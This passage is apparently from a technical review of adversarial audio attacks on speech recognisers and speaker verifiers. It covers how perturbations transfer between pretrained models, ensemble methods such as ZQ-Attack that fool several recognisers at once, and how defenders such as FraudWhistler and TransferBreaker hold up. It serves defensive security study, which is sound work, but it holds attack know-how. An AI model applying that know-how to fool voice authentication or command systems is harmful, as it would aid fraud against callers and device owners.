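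| Task | Detector | Successful attacks caught | Ordinary clips rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | FraudWhistler | 97% | 5.7% |
| Verification | WaveGuard | 77% | 8.0% |
| Verification | Partial against whole clip | 50% | 5.3% |
| Closed-set identification | FraudWhistler | 100% | 5.7% |
| Closed-set identification | WaveGuard | 88% | 4.0% |
| Closed-set identification | Partial against whole clip | 54% | 8.0% |
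| Open-set identification | FraudWhistler | 98% | 7.3% |
| Open-set identification | WaveGuard | 83% | 5.3% |
| Open-set identification | Partial against whole clip | 53% | 6.7% |

FraudWhistler did best in all three tasks, although the other detectors were designed for transcripts. Its weakness is false alarms. A bank would soon stop using it because it would turn away about one genuine caller in 17.

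The detector also needs the verifier's scores. When Wang and colleagues gave it only the verifier's accept-or-reject decisions, the detector let through just 31% of ordinary clips.

To simulate an adaptive attacker, the team optimised perturbations to fool the speaker model on the original clip and on all six kinds of altered copy. As the perturbations got louder, more attacks succeeded, but 31 volunteers found them easier to recognise as attacks. At the loudness where FraudWhistler and the volunteers were equally accurate, both scored 84%. The team calls this the worst case because a listener would do better on anything louder.

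That reasoning assumes someone is listening, so 84% is not a lower limit for an automated telephone line. About three quarters of the attacks succeeded by the time the signal-to-noise ratio had fallen to about 15 dB, where the perturbation has roughly 3% of the recording's power.

### How this compares with using separate models

No published test appears to compare a one-model detector with a several-model detector on the same clips. The closest comparison is between WaveGuard and MVP-EARS, which were both tested against Carlini and Wagner's attack on DeepSpeech. WaveGuard's accuracy was 98.5% to 100%, about the same as MVP-EARS's, but it was tested on far fewer clips. A detector that catches all of 100 attacks could still have a true miss rate of up to 3%. There also seems to be no such comparison with twin models for speaker verification.

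Checking an altered copy roughly doubles the total computing, as adding a separate recogniser of the same size would, because the recogniser has to process both the original and the copy. Altering the audio adds some time as well. In *WaveGuard*'s tests, it took between 0.001 and 0.8 seconds per clip, while DeepSpeech took 2.5 seconds per clip on an ordinary processor. Using one model does save memory, because the defender stores only one set of weights.

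Wang and colleagues report that FraudWhistler adds 1.9% to the running time, but that figure covers only making the copies and classifying the results. The speaker model also has to run eight more times, at about 0.18 seconds each.

Using a single recogniser should avoid many of the false alarms that come from differences in writing style, such as when one model writes digits and another writes number words. If the recogniser mistranscribes an accent consistently, the transcripts still match. But when it can barely recognise the speech, a slight alteration to the audio may change the transcript. Speakers whom the model transcribes poorly could therefore still get more false alarms, and WaveGuard's 100 recordings are too few to show whether they do.

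The methods need very different amounts of **training data**. Adding noise needs none, only some ordinary clips to set the threshold. A defender can download a codec, but its quality depends on the large collection of recordings it was trained on. When Bai and colleagues retrained three codecs on a much smaller collection of audiobook readings, the codecs caught only 58% to 75% of attacks, even with 10% false alarms. The learned-noise method from 2026 also needs examples of attacks. A ready-made second recogniser needs no training, though MVP-EARS used attack examples to train the classifier that compares the transcripts.

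Sharing weights should hurt resistance to adaptive attackers most. A defender can keep a separate checking model secret, but an attacker who has the protected model and knows the alteration can recreate the model's answer to any altered copy. Random alterations help a little, because the attacker has to find a perturbation that works for most versions of the noise. In Wang and colleagues' screening, white noise kept most of its effect against an adaptive attacker, while smoothing the waveform lost all of it.

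The vocoder, ensemble and codec results all come from attacks on the verifier alone. In 2026, Bai and colleagues tested attackers who knew about the purifier, but these attackers optimised only the purified copy's score. With plain noise as the purifier, the attacks raised the verifier's equal error rate to 42% on the noisy copy but only 2.4% on the original audio, close to the usual 1.25%. Fooling the verifier on the copy alone doesn't help the attacker if the system acts on the original clip's score. With the learned noise, the error rate was 11% on the copy and 15% on the original, so some clips may have fooled the verifier on both. The test doesn't show how many would have passed a comparison of the two scores.

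## Attacks that fool several models at once

A separate checking model is a useful defence only if an attacker who knows about it finds it hard to make it agree with the protected model. This can be easy if the two recognisers share weaknesses, which they may if developers built them from the same pretrained base or pretrained them in similar ways. An attacker can also make it easier by computing one perturbation on several models together, which favours changes that work on all of them.

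### Recognisers that learn from unlabelled speech

Many recent recognisers learn in two stages. In the first, called self-supervised learning, the network learns to fill in hidden parts of speech recordings, using large amounts of speech without transcripts. Developers then train it further on a smaller amount of transcribed speech. Wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT, Data2Vec and WavLM all begin with self-supervised learning.

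In *Watch What You Pretrain For*, Olivier, Abdullah and Raj (2022) found that targeted attacks transfer between such recognisers. Abdullah had also led the tests on copies of DeepSpeech, in which no attack transferred. The team altered 85 short recordings of read speech, each with a target sentence of similar length. They computed every perturbation on wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT together, and used a third model, Data2Vec Base, to pick the version most likely to transfer.

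Each score in the table is 100% minus the word error rate against the attacker's sentence, so a score of 80% means that roughly four words in five were the attacker's. The last column, calculated from the scores, gives the smallest possible average difference between each model's transcript and that of wav2vec 2.0 Large.

| Model | Pretraining speech | Score at 30 dB | Score at 22 dB | Fewest edits at 22 dB, per 100 words |
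|---|---|---|---|---|
| wav2vec 2.0 Large (source) | Audiobooks, 60,000 hours | 88.0% | 98.4% | – |
| HuBERT Large (source) | Audiobooks, 60,000 hours | 87.2% | 98.5% | 0.1 |
| HuBERT XLarge | Audiobooks, 60,000 hours | 80.9% | 95.5% | 2.9 |
| Data2Vec Large | Audiobooks, 960 hours | 66.0% | 86.4% | 12.0 |
| wav2vec 2.0 Large | Audiobooks, 960 hours | 50.7% | 49.4% | 49.0 |
| wav2vec 2.0 Large | Common Voice | 19.7% | 36.1% | 62.3 |
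| WavLM Base | Audiobooks and other speech | 21.7% | 22.9% | 75.5 |
| CRDNN | None | 5.9% | 1.5% | 96.9 |
| Transformer | None | 6.5% | 1.2% | 97.2 |

The attacks were computed without HuBERT XLarge, yet at 22 dB its transcripts differed from the attacker's sentence by only 4.5 errors per 100 words. Its transcripts and those of wav2vec 2.0 Large therefore differed by 2.9 to 6.1 edits per 100 words. On ordinary recordings, where their error rates are 1.8% and 2.0%, they differ by 0.2 to 3.8 edits per 100 words. A detector comparing these two models would have very little evidence for telling attacks from ordinary recordings.

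The last two recognisers, which learned only from transcribed speech, reacted differently. They got about three quarters of the original words wrong at 22 dB, but almost never output the attacker's words. Raising the perturbation's power about sixfold, from 30 to 22 dB, even lowered their scores. Comparing transcripts with either of them as the checking model should catch nearly all of these attacks.

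To test whether pretraining was the cause, the team trained versions of wav2vec 2.0 without it. They scored these tests by character, a measure on which two unrelated sentences already get 15% to 20%. Attacks computed on one pretrained wav2vec 2.0 model scored 25% to 47% on other pretrained versions with a different base, but only 7% to 11% on the versions without pretraining. Attacks computed on the versions without pretraining scored below 4% on the pretrained ones. All these models take the raw waveform and have nearly the same design, so neither the input nor the design can explain the difference.

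The versions without pretraining were also less accurate, with word error rates of 9% to 11%. But attacks still transferred to pretrained models that the team had deliberately made about as inaccurate by training them on very little transcribed speech, so pretraining is a more likely cause of the transfer than accuracy.

### Many recognisers from one base

The same experiments include four recognisers fine-tuned from a single pretrained wav2vec 2.0 Base model, using 960 hours, 100 hours, 10 hours and one hour of transcribed speech. Attacks computed on one of the four scored 18% to 60% on the others, this time counting whole words. Attacks from these four scored at most 11%, and usually zero, on recognisers built from other pretrained models.

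Olivier and colleagues computed each of these attacks on a single source model, so they were weaker than the headline attacks. The source model's transcripts were much closer to the attacker's sentence than those of the related models. In every pair, the two transcripts differed by an average of at least 30 edits per 100 words, so comparing them would still flag many of the attacks. Some clips may have transferred perfectly despite that average.

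Nafez and colleagues studied the same relationship with larger models and untargeted attacks. They trained four public recognisers (two versions of Whisper, wav2vec 2.0 and MMS-1B) further on Polish, Portuguese and Arabic, as a company might do privately. They then computed attacks on the public originals and tested them on the private versions. The attacks raised the average word error rate from 16.4% to 92.6%, although the signal-to-noise ratio was at least 27 dB.

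In a separate test on Polish parliamentary speech, increasing further training from 30 to 1,000 hours lowered the error rate under attack by only four or five percentage points, to about 82%. Keeping a fine-tuned model private therefore gives little protection if the attacker can guess which public model it came from.

Two such models may still disagree, since they can get the same sentence wrong in different ways. For Polish, the private version of Whisper Medium had an error rate of 86.7% under attack. Two private versions with that error rate could produce the same wrong transcript, or transcripts that differ by as many as 173 edits per 100 spoken words.

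A Whisper model and a wav2vec 2.0 model would probably disagree about a ruined clip because they tend to fail in different ways. A ruined Whisper transcript often contains fluent text unrelated to the recording. In one Portuguese example, Whisper transcribed a sentence about a late train as a credit for volunteer subtitlers, followed by thanks for watching. Wav2vec 2.0 and MMS-1B tend to break words into misspelled fragments instead. Two Whisper models, though, might both output the same stock phrase.

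To settle this, a researcher could play each attack to two recognisers fine-tuned from the same base and count the edits between their transcripts of each clip. A threshold set on ordinary recordings, say at a 1% false alarm rate, would then give a detection rate. Repeating the test with a checking model from an unrelated base would show how much of any loss in detection comes from the shared base. Nafez and colleagues have released their code, so most of what the test needs already exists. Targeted attacks would need a separate test, since the team did not try any.

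### Why shared features carry an attack across

Olivier and colleagues suggest that pretraining leads different networks to learn many of the same cues. Their explanation is that speech is redundant, so a recogniser needs only some of the available cues to transcribe it, and two recognisers trained from scratch can learn different ones even if they have the same design. Pretraining a network to predict hidden stretches of sound is a much broader task, which requires it to learn as many cues as it can.

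An invented example shows how much pretraining could help an attack on one speech recogniser fool another. Suppose speech offers ten cues and each recogniser trained from scratch learns five of them at random. If an attack relies on three cues that the first model learned, the second model will have learned all three only 8% of the time. If pretraining leads each model to learn nine of the ten cues, that figure rises to 70%. For an attack that relies on only one cue, the figures are 50% without pretraining and 90% with it.

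The team did not measure how many features the models share, which it says would be difficult. It did test the related prediction that less demanding attacks transfer better. In a test with five small recognisers trained from scratch, the attack only had to add "But" to the start of the transcript. On average, 18% of these attacks transferred, far more than when the attacker dictates the whole sentence. Comparing transcripts would probably miss such a small change anyway.

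In an experiment with image classifiers, more than 30% of attacks transferred when the attacker dictated only the top label. As the attacker dictated the order of more labels, the rate fell to about 10%, no better than chance, though the attack still worked on the source model.

The same idea explains the benefit of computing an attack on several models. Olivier and colleagues' account is about features, but it can be put in terms of gradients, whose alignment governs how well small perturbations transfer. Suppose that every model's gradient has a shared part of length s and a private part of length p, and that the private parts point in unrelated directions. When an attacker averages the gradients of K models, the shared part keeps its length and the private part shrinks to p/√K. For a perturbation of size ε in the average direction:

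**rise in an unseen model's loss ≈ ε s² / √(s² + p²/K)**

If s is 1 and p is 3, one source model gives a rise of 0.32ε and four give 0.55ε. If a source model shares an origin with the target and this reduces p to 1, that model alone gives 0.71ε. In this simplified picture, an attacker gains more from one source model closely related to the target than from four unrelated ones.

### One attack computed on several models

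Three projects have tried to make attacks less dependent on one source model. Their success rates are hard to compare because each team counted something different.

Guo, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Towards the Transferable Audio Adversarial Attack via Ensemble Methods*, began with a single Kaldi model and switched off random parts of it while computing the attack, so that it behaved like many slightly different models. They hid the command "turn off the light" in 20 recordings and tried them on three Chinese commercial services. Thirteen worked on Baidu's service, 12 on iFlytek's and 11 on Alibaba's, compared with one or two on each when no parts of the model were switched off.

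Those figures make the method look more effective than it is, because the team submitted up to 200 versions of each recording to a service and counted the recording as a success if any version worked. Adding random noise while computing the attack did nearly as well at one setting, but at that setting the noise completely covered the original recording. Guo and colleagues also combined several models and report that the resulting audio fooled a commercial service.

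*Zero-Query Adversarial Attack on Black-box Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2024) describes ZQ-Attack, which is a bigger threat to disagreement detectors because it needs no access to the target. The paper computes each attack on four small public recognisers, two with convolutional networks and two with Transformers. The perturbation starts as a faint synthetic voice speaking the command under a song. The attack then makes it harder for people to hear while still fooling all four models.

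| Systems tested | Commands that worked | Average SNR |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Azure, Tencent, Alibaba and OpenAI services | 10 of 10 on each | 21.9 dB |
| 16 public recognisers | 10 of 10 on each | 19.7 dB |
| Apple Siri and Amazon Alexa, through a loudspeaker | 10 of 10 on each | 15.8 dB |

At 21.9 dB the perturbation has about 1/155 of the song's power, and at 15.8 dB about 1/38. The loudspeaker tests were in a quiet office, with the speaker about 10 centimetres from the device.

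In these counts, a command succeeds if at least one of its examples works. Across all examples, the average success rate on the 16 public recognisers was 65%, but it varied widely between recognisers.

| Receiving recogniser | Relation to the source models | Examples that transferred | Error rate on clean speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conformer-Transducer, medium | Larger version of a source | 99% | 2.1% |
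| Conformer-CTC, medium | Larger version of a source | 98% | 2.6% |
| Whisper, average of four sizes | None | 82% | 2.7–5.0% |
| ContextNet, medium | Larger version of a source | 50% | 2.2% |
| Jasper | Different model, also convolutional | 25% | 3.9% |
| QuartzNet | Different model, also convolutional | 22% | 3.8% |
| Citrinet, medium | Larger version of a source | 16% | 3.7% |

Similarity to a source model poorly predicted which models an attack would fool. Whisper was much easier to fool than Citrinet, even though Citrinet was a source model and Whisper was not. Among comparable models, the more accurate ones tended to be easier to fool. The team suspects that better recognisers pick up subtle perturbations more readily. This is plausible if the perturbation still contains a trace of real speech, since a good recogniser should detect a faint voice behind music. Replacing a checking model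 with a more accurate one could therefore reduce false alarms but miss more attacks.

Suppose medium Conformer-CTC is the protected model and QuartzNet checks it. About 22% of the examples also fool QuartzNet, so comparing transcripts could catch at most about 80% of the attacks. If an attacker has ten examples and each has an independent 22% chance of passing, at least one will get through 92% of the time. This could help explain why all ten commands got past the simplified version of MVP-EARS even though many individual examples failed to transfer to some recognisers.

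Using more source models also made the attacks quieter and more successful. The attacks worked for 81% of commands with one source model, 99% with two and 100% with four. Perturbations computed on four models had less than a third of the power of those computed on one, so defenders can't count on each added checking model to make attacks harder. Generating a set of examples on four models took about ten minutes on one consumer graphics card.

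People usually noticed that something was wrong with the altered songs but rarely understood the commands in them. When 38 volunteers heard the songs through a laptop's speakers, they called 13% of them normal and 72% noisy, and heard speech in the remaining 15%. They understood only 4% of the commands, even after a second listen. With noise-cancelling headphones, they understood 23%.

The newest of the three projects, *Boosting the Transferability of Audio Adversarial Examples with Acoustic Representation Optimization* (Jin, Su and colleagues, 2025), uses basic acoustic features of speech to help attacks transfer between models. It computes attacks on DeepSpeech 2 while also pushing the clip's representation in the early layers of WavLM towards that of a real recording of the target sentence. Early layers describe simple acoustic patterns and worked better than later ones, which depend more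 on how a particular model was trained. This fits the idea that attacks transfer through features that every recogniser needs.

For one of the older attacks the team tried to improve, the success rate rose from 12.5% to 38.5% on Alibaba's service, from 26% to 62% on iFlytek's, and from 29.5% to 60% on Whisper large-v3. But an attack counted as successful if it made just over half the characters in the transcript wrong. The perturbations were also loud, with about 13% of the recording's power (a signal-to-noise ratio of 8.8 dB). The ratios for the other two attacks were about 8 and 13 dB.

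A detector comparing DeepSpeech 2 with Whisper would still find a difference. Under the improved attack, their word error rates were 110% and 77%, so their transcripts differed by at least 33 edits per 100 spoken words. Without the improvement, the minimum was 62. This method leaves a smaller margin for detection, whereas ZQ-Attack often removes it.

### What the attacker has to know

An attacker with copies of every model in the detector can use them all when computing an adversarial example. ZQ-Attack shows that this is possible for at least four recognisers. It keeps an example only if all four source models output exactly the target command, so a detector made of those four would miss every example the attack produces.

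Defenders usually try to keep the checking models secret. Nafez and colleagues made the best measurement of how much this secrecy helps. They tested a recogniser trained with their defence, TransferBreaker, against attackers with different amounts of knowledge. The figures are word error rates under untargeted attack, so a higher rate means a more successful attack.

| What the attacker has | Polish, Whisper Medium | Polish, wav2vec 2.0 | Portuguese, Whisper Medium | Portuguese, wav2vec 2.0 |
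|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the public base | 24.2% | 24.8% | 21.7% | 32.7% |
| The training method, with other data | 44.1% | 40.7% | 44.7% | 48.9% |
| The training method and the same data | 48.6% | 45.2% | 49.1% | 53.4% |
| The model itself | 57.5% | 54.5% | 58.3% | 61.0% |

An attacker who knows the training method can train a substitute model and attack that instead. Knowing the method gained the attacker 16 to 23 points, knowing the defender's training data added four or five, and knowing the finished model added another eight or nine. The method therefore helps the attacker most, and it is also the hardest to keep secret because defenders tend to use published methods. These tests covered only one model, so hiding a checking model may hinder an attacker more or less than these figures suggest.

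Microsoft, Tencent and Alibaba don't publish the designs of their speech recognisers, but ZQ-Attack worked on all three without querying them while computing the perturbation.

The defender could also choose a checking model at random for each clip. If an attack fools the protected model and k of the N possible checking models, then:

**detection rate = 1 − k/N**

If the detector draws one of five candidates at random and the attack fools two of them, it catches 60% of attempts. Running all five and flagging any disagreement would catch every attempt, so the random draw saves computing but adds no security. An attacker who can try three times has a 78% chance of getting through at least once. The draw helps most when the attacker has to guess which model will be used and gets only one attempt. It doesn't help against an attack that fools all the candidates.

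Tests on image classifiers give little reason for optimism. In *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017), He, Wei and colleagues examined three defences that each combine several weaker ones, including one that treats disagreement among specialist classifiers as a warning sign. An attacker who knew how the defences worked got past all three with small perturbations. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues defeated thirteen published defences, including one that trains the members of an ensemble to give diverse predictions. The developers of many of these defences had already tested them with adaptive attacks, but those attacks were too weak.

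The image results show that a developer's failure to beat their own detector is weak evidence that nobody else can. They don't prove that comparing transcripts must fail, because speech recognisers are harder to fool together than image classifiers, since the attacker has to control a whole sentence.

For speech, one experiment comes close to an adaptive attack on a two-model comparison. Nafez and colleagues computed perturbations on a public base model and a partly hardened version of it together. With Polish Whisper Medium, the two models' error rates were 70.0% and 63.3%, so their transcripts were guaranteed to differ by only 6.7 edits per 100 words, compared with 95.7 when the attack used the base model alone. The attacker was trying to ruin both transcripts, not to make them match, and the true difference could be much larger than the guaranteed minimum.

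### The defender's replies

Several defenses might work against transferable attacks, but most of the evidence for them comes from experiments on transfer or accuracy, not from tests of a working detector.

| Reply | Closest evidence | Tested as a detector against transferable attacks? |
|---|---|---|
| Compare more recognisers | ZQ-Attack against two to four recognisers | Yes, and every command got through |
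| Use models with unrelated origins | Transfer from pretrained models to models trained from scratch | No |
| Use different input types | Transfer between waveform and spectrogram classifiers | No |
| Train a model to resist transferred attacks | Error rates with TransferBreaker | No |
| Choose checking models at random | Calculation only | No |

Choosing a checking model of **unrelated origin** to the protected model looks like the easiest improvement. If the protected model is a fine-tuned wav2vec 2.0, the checking model should not be another one, or preferably HuBERT or Data2Vec either. In Olivier and colleagues' tests, the recognisers trained from scratch almost never output the attacker's sentence. These recognisers had error rates of only 2.3% and 2.9% on clean audiobook speech, so using one as the checking model need not cause many extra false alarms on that kind of speech.

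The protection depends on the attacker using only pretrained source models. An attacker who suspects a checking model trained from scratch can add a similar one to the source models. ZQ-Attack also fooled Whisper most of the time without using it as a source, so a separate origin isn't enough. The same advice applies to speaker and emotion classifiers, many of which developers now build on wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT or WavLM.

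Using models that take different types of input is a less certain remedy. Tian and colleagues found that attacks transferred poorly between waveform and spectrogram classifiers, but their classifiers were for street noises and ships, not speech. In the speech experiments, attacks also transferred poorly between two wav2vec 2.0 models that both took waveforms, if only one had been pretrained. Input type can't explain that result, so it may matter less than training for speech recognisers.

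All 16 public recognisers in the ZQ-Attack tests work from spectrograms, as do its four source models. Nobody appears to have tested its examples on a waveform recogniser such as wav2vec 2.0. If the commands survive mainly as faint speech, a waveform recogniser will probably transcribe them too. If they depend on quirks of spectrogram models, a waveform recogniser might be a good checking model. Either result would be useful to a defender, and the test needs only the existing audio.

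**Training against transferred attacks** has the strongest experimental support. TransferBreaker trains the private model on a mixture of ordinary recordings, attacks computed on the public base, and attacks computed on the base and the private model together. It also penalises the private model when its internal representation of an attacked clip moves away from the base's representation of the original. Averaged over three languages and four models, the error rate under attacks computed on the base was 27.8%, compared with 92.6% after ordinary fine-tuning and 42.8% after standard adversarial training.

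Hardening the models raised the error rate on ordinary speech from 16.4% to 18.9% and slowed training. Each pass through the Polish data took 5.2 hours for Whisper Medium instead of 25 minutes. But the hardened models lost less accuracy than ordinary ones when the team added background voices, which might reduce false alarms in noisy places.

Nafez and colleagues designed TransferBreaker to keep transcripts correct, but it could also improve a detector. The defender would use the hardened model as the protected model and its public base as the checking model. An attack computed on the base would ruin the base's transcript and leave the hardened model's mostly intact. This resembles the twin-model design of Peng and colleagues, except that the system acts on the robust model's transcript.

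The table compares this with ordinary fine-tuning. Calculated from the team's results for Polish, the figures are the largest possible average difference between the two transcripts on ordinary speech and the smallest possible average difference under attack, in edits per 100 spoken words.

| Model | Ordinary fine-tuning: normal speech, at most | Ordinary fine-tuning: attacks, at least | TransferBreaker: normal speech, at most | TransferBreaker: attacks, at least |
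|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper Medium | 24.9 | 31.4 | 27.3 | 93.9 |
| Whisper Large V3 Turbo | 23.0 | 59.6 | 25.2 | 107.2 |
| wav2vec 2.0 | 31.0 | 15.8 | 35.6 | 77.2 |
| MMS-1B | 21.8 | 20.7 | 23.6 | 87.5 |

With TransferBreaker, the two ranges are far apart for all four models. Even with ordinary fine-tuning, they don't overlap for either version of Whisper, so these attacks must on average increase the disagreement between a private Whisper and its public base. This comparison can therefore be useful despite the models' shared origin, at least for untargeted attacks computed on the base alone.

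Averages could still be misleading here, because a Whisper model that gets stuck repeating itself can add hundreds of wrong words to one transcript, and a few such clips could account for much of the difference. Calculating a detection rate requires the number of clips that exceed a threshold number of edits, which can't be worked out from the average.

The pairing would also face attackers who know about it. In the experiments, attackers using a substitute trained by the same method raised the hardened models' average error rate to 43.1% for Polish and Portuguese, only slightly below the 45.0% for standard adversarial training. Combining several substitutes from one training run added only two or three points. To deceive a detector as well, which these attackers did not try to do, an attacker would have to make the two wrong transcripts similar. The experiments don't measure how much louder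 that would make the perturbation, which is the figure a defender most needs.
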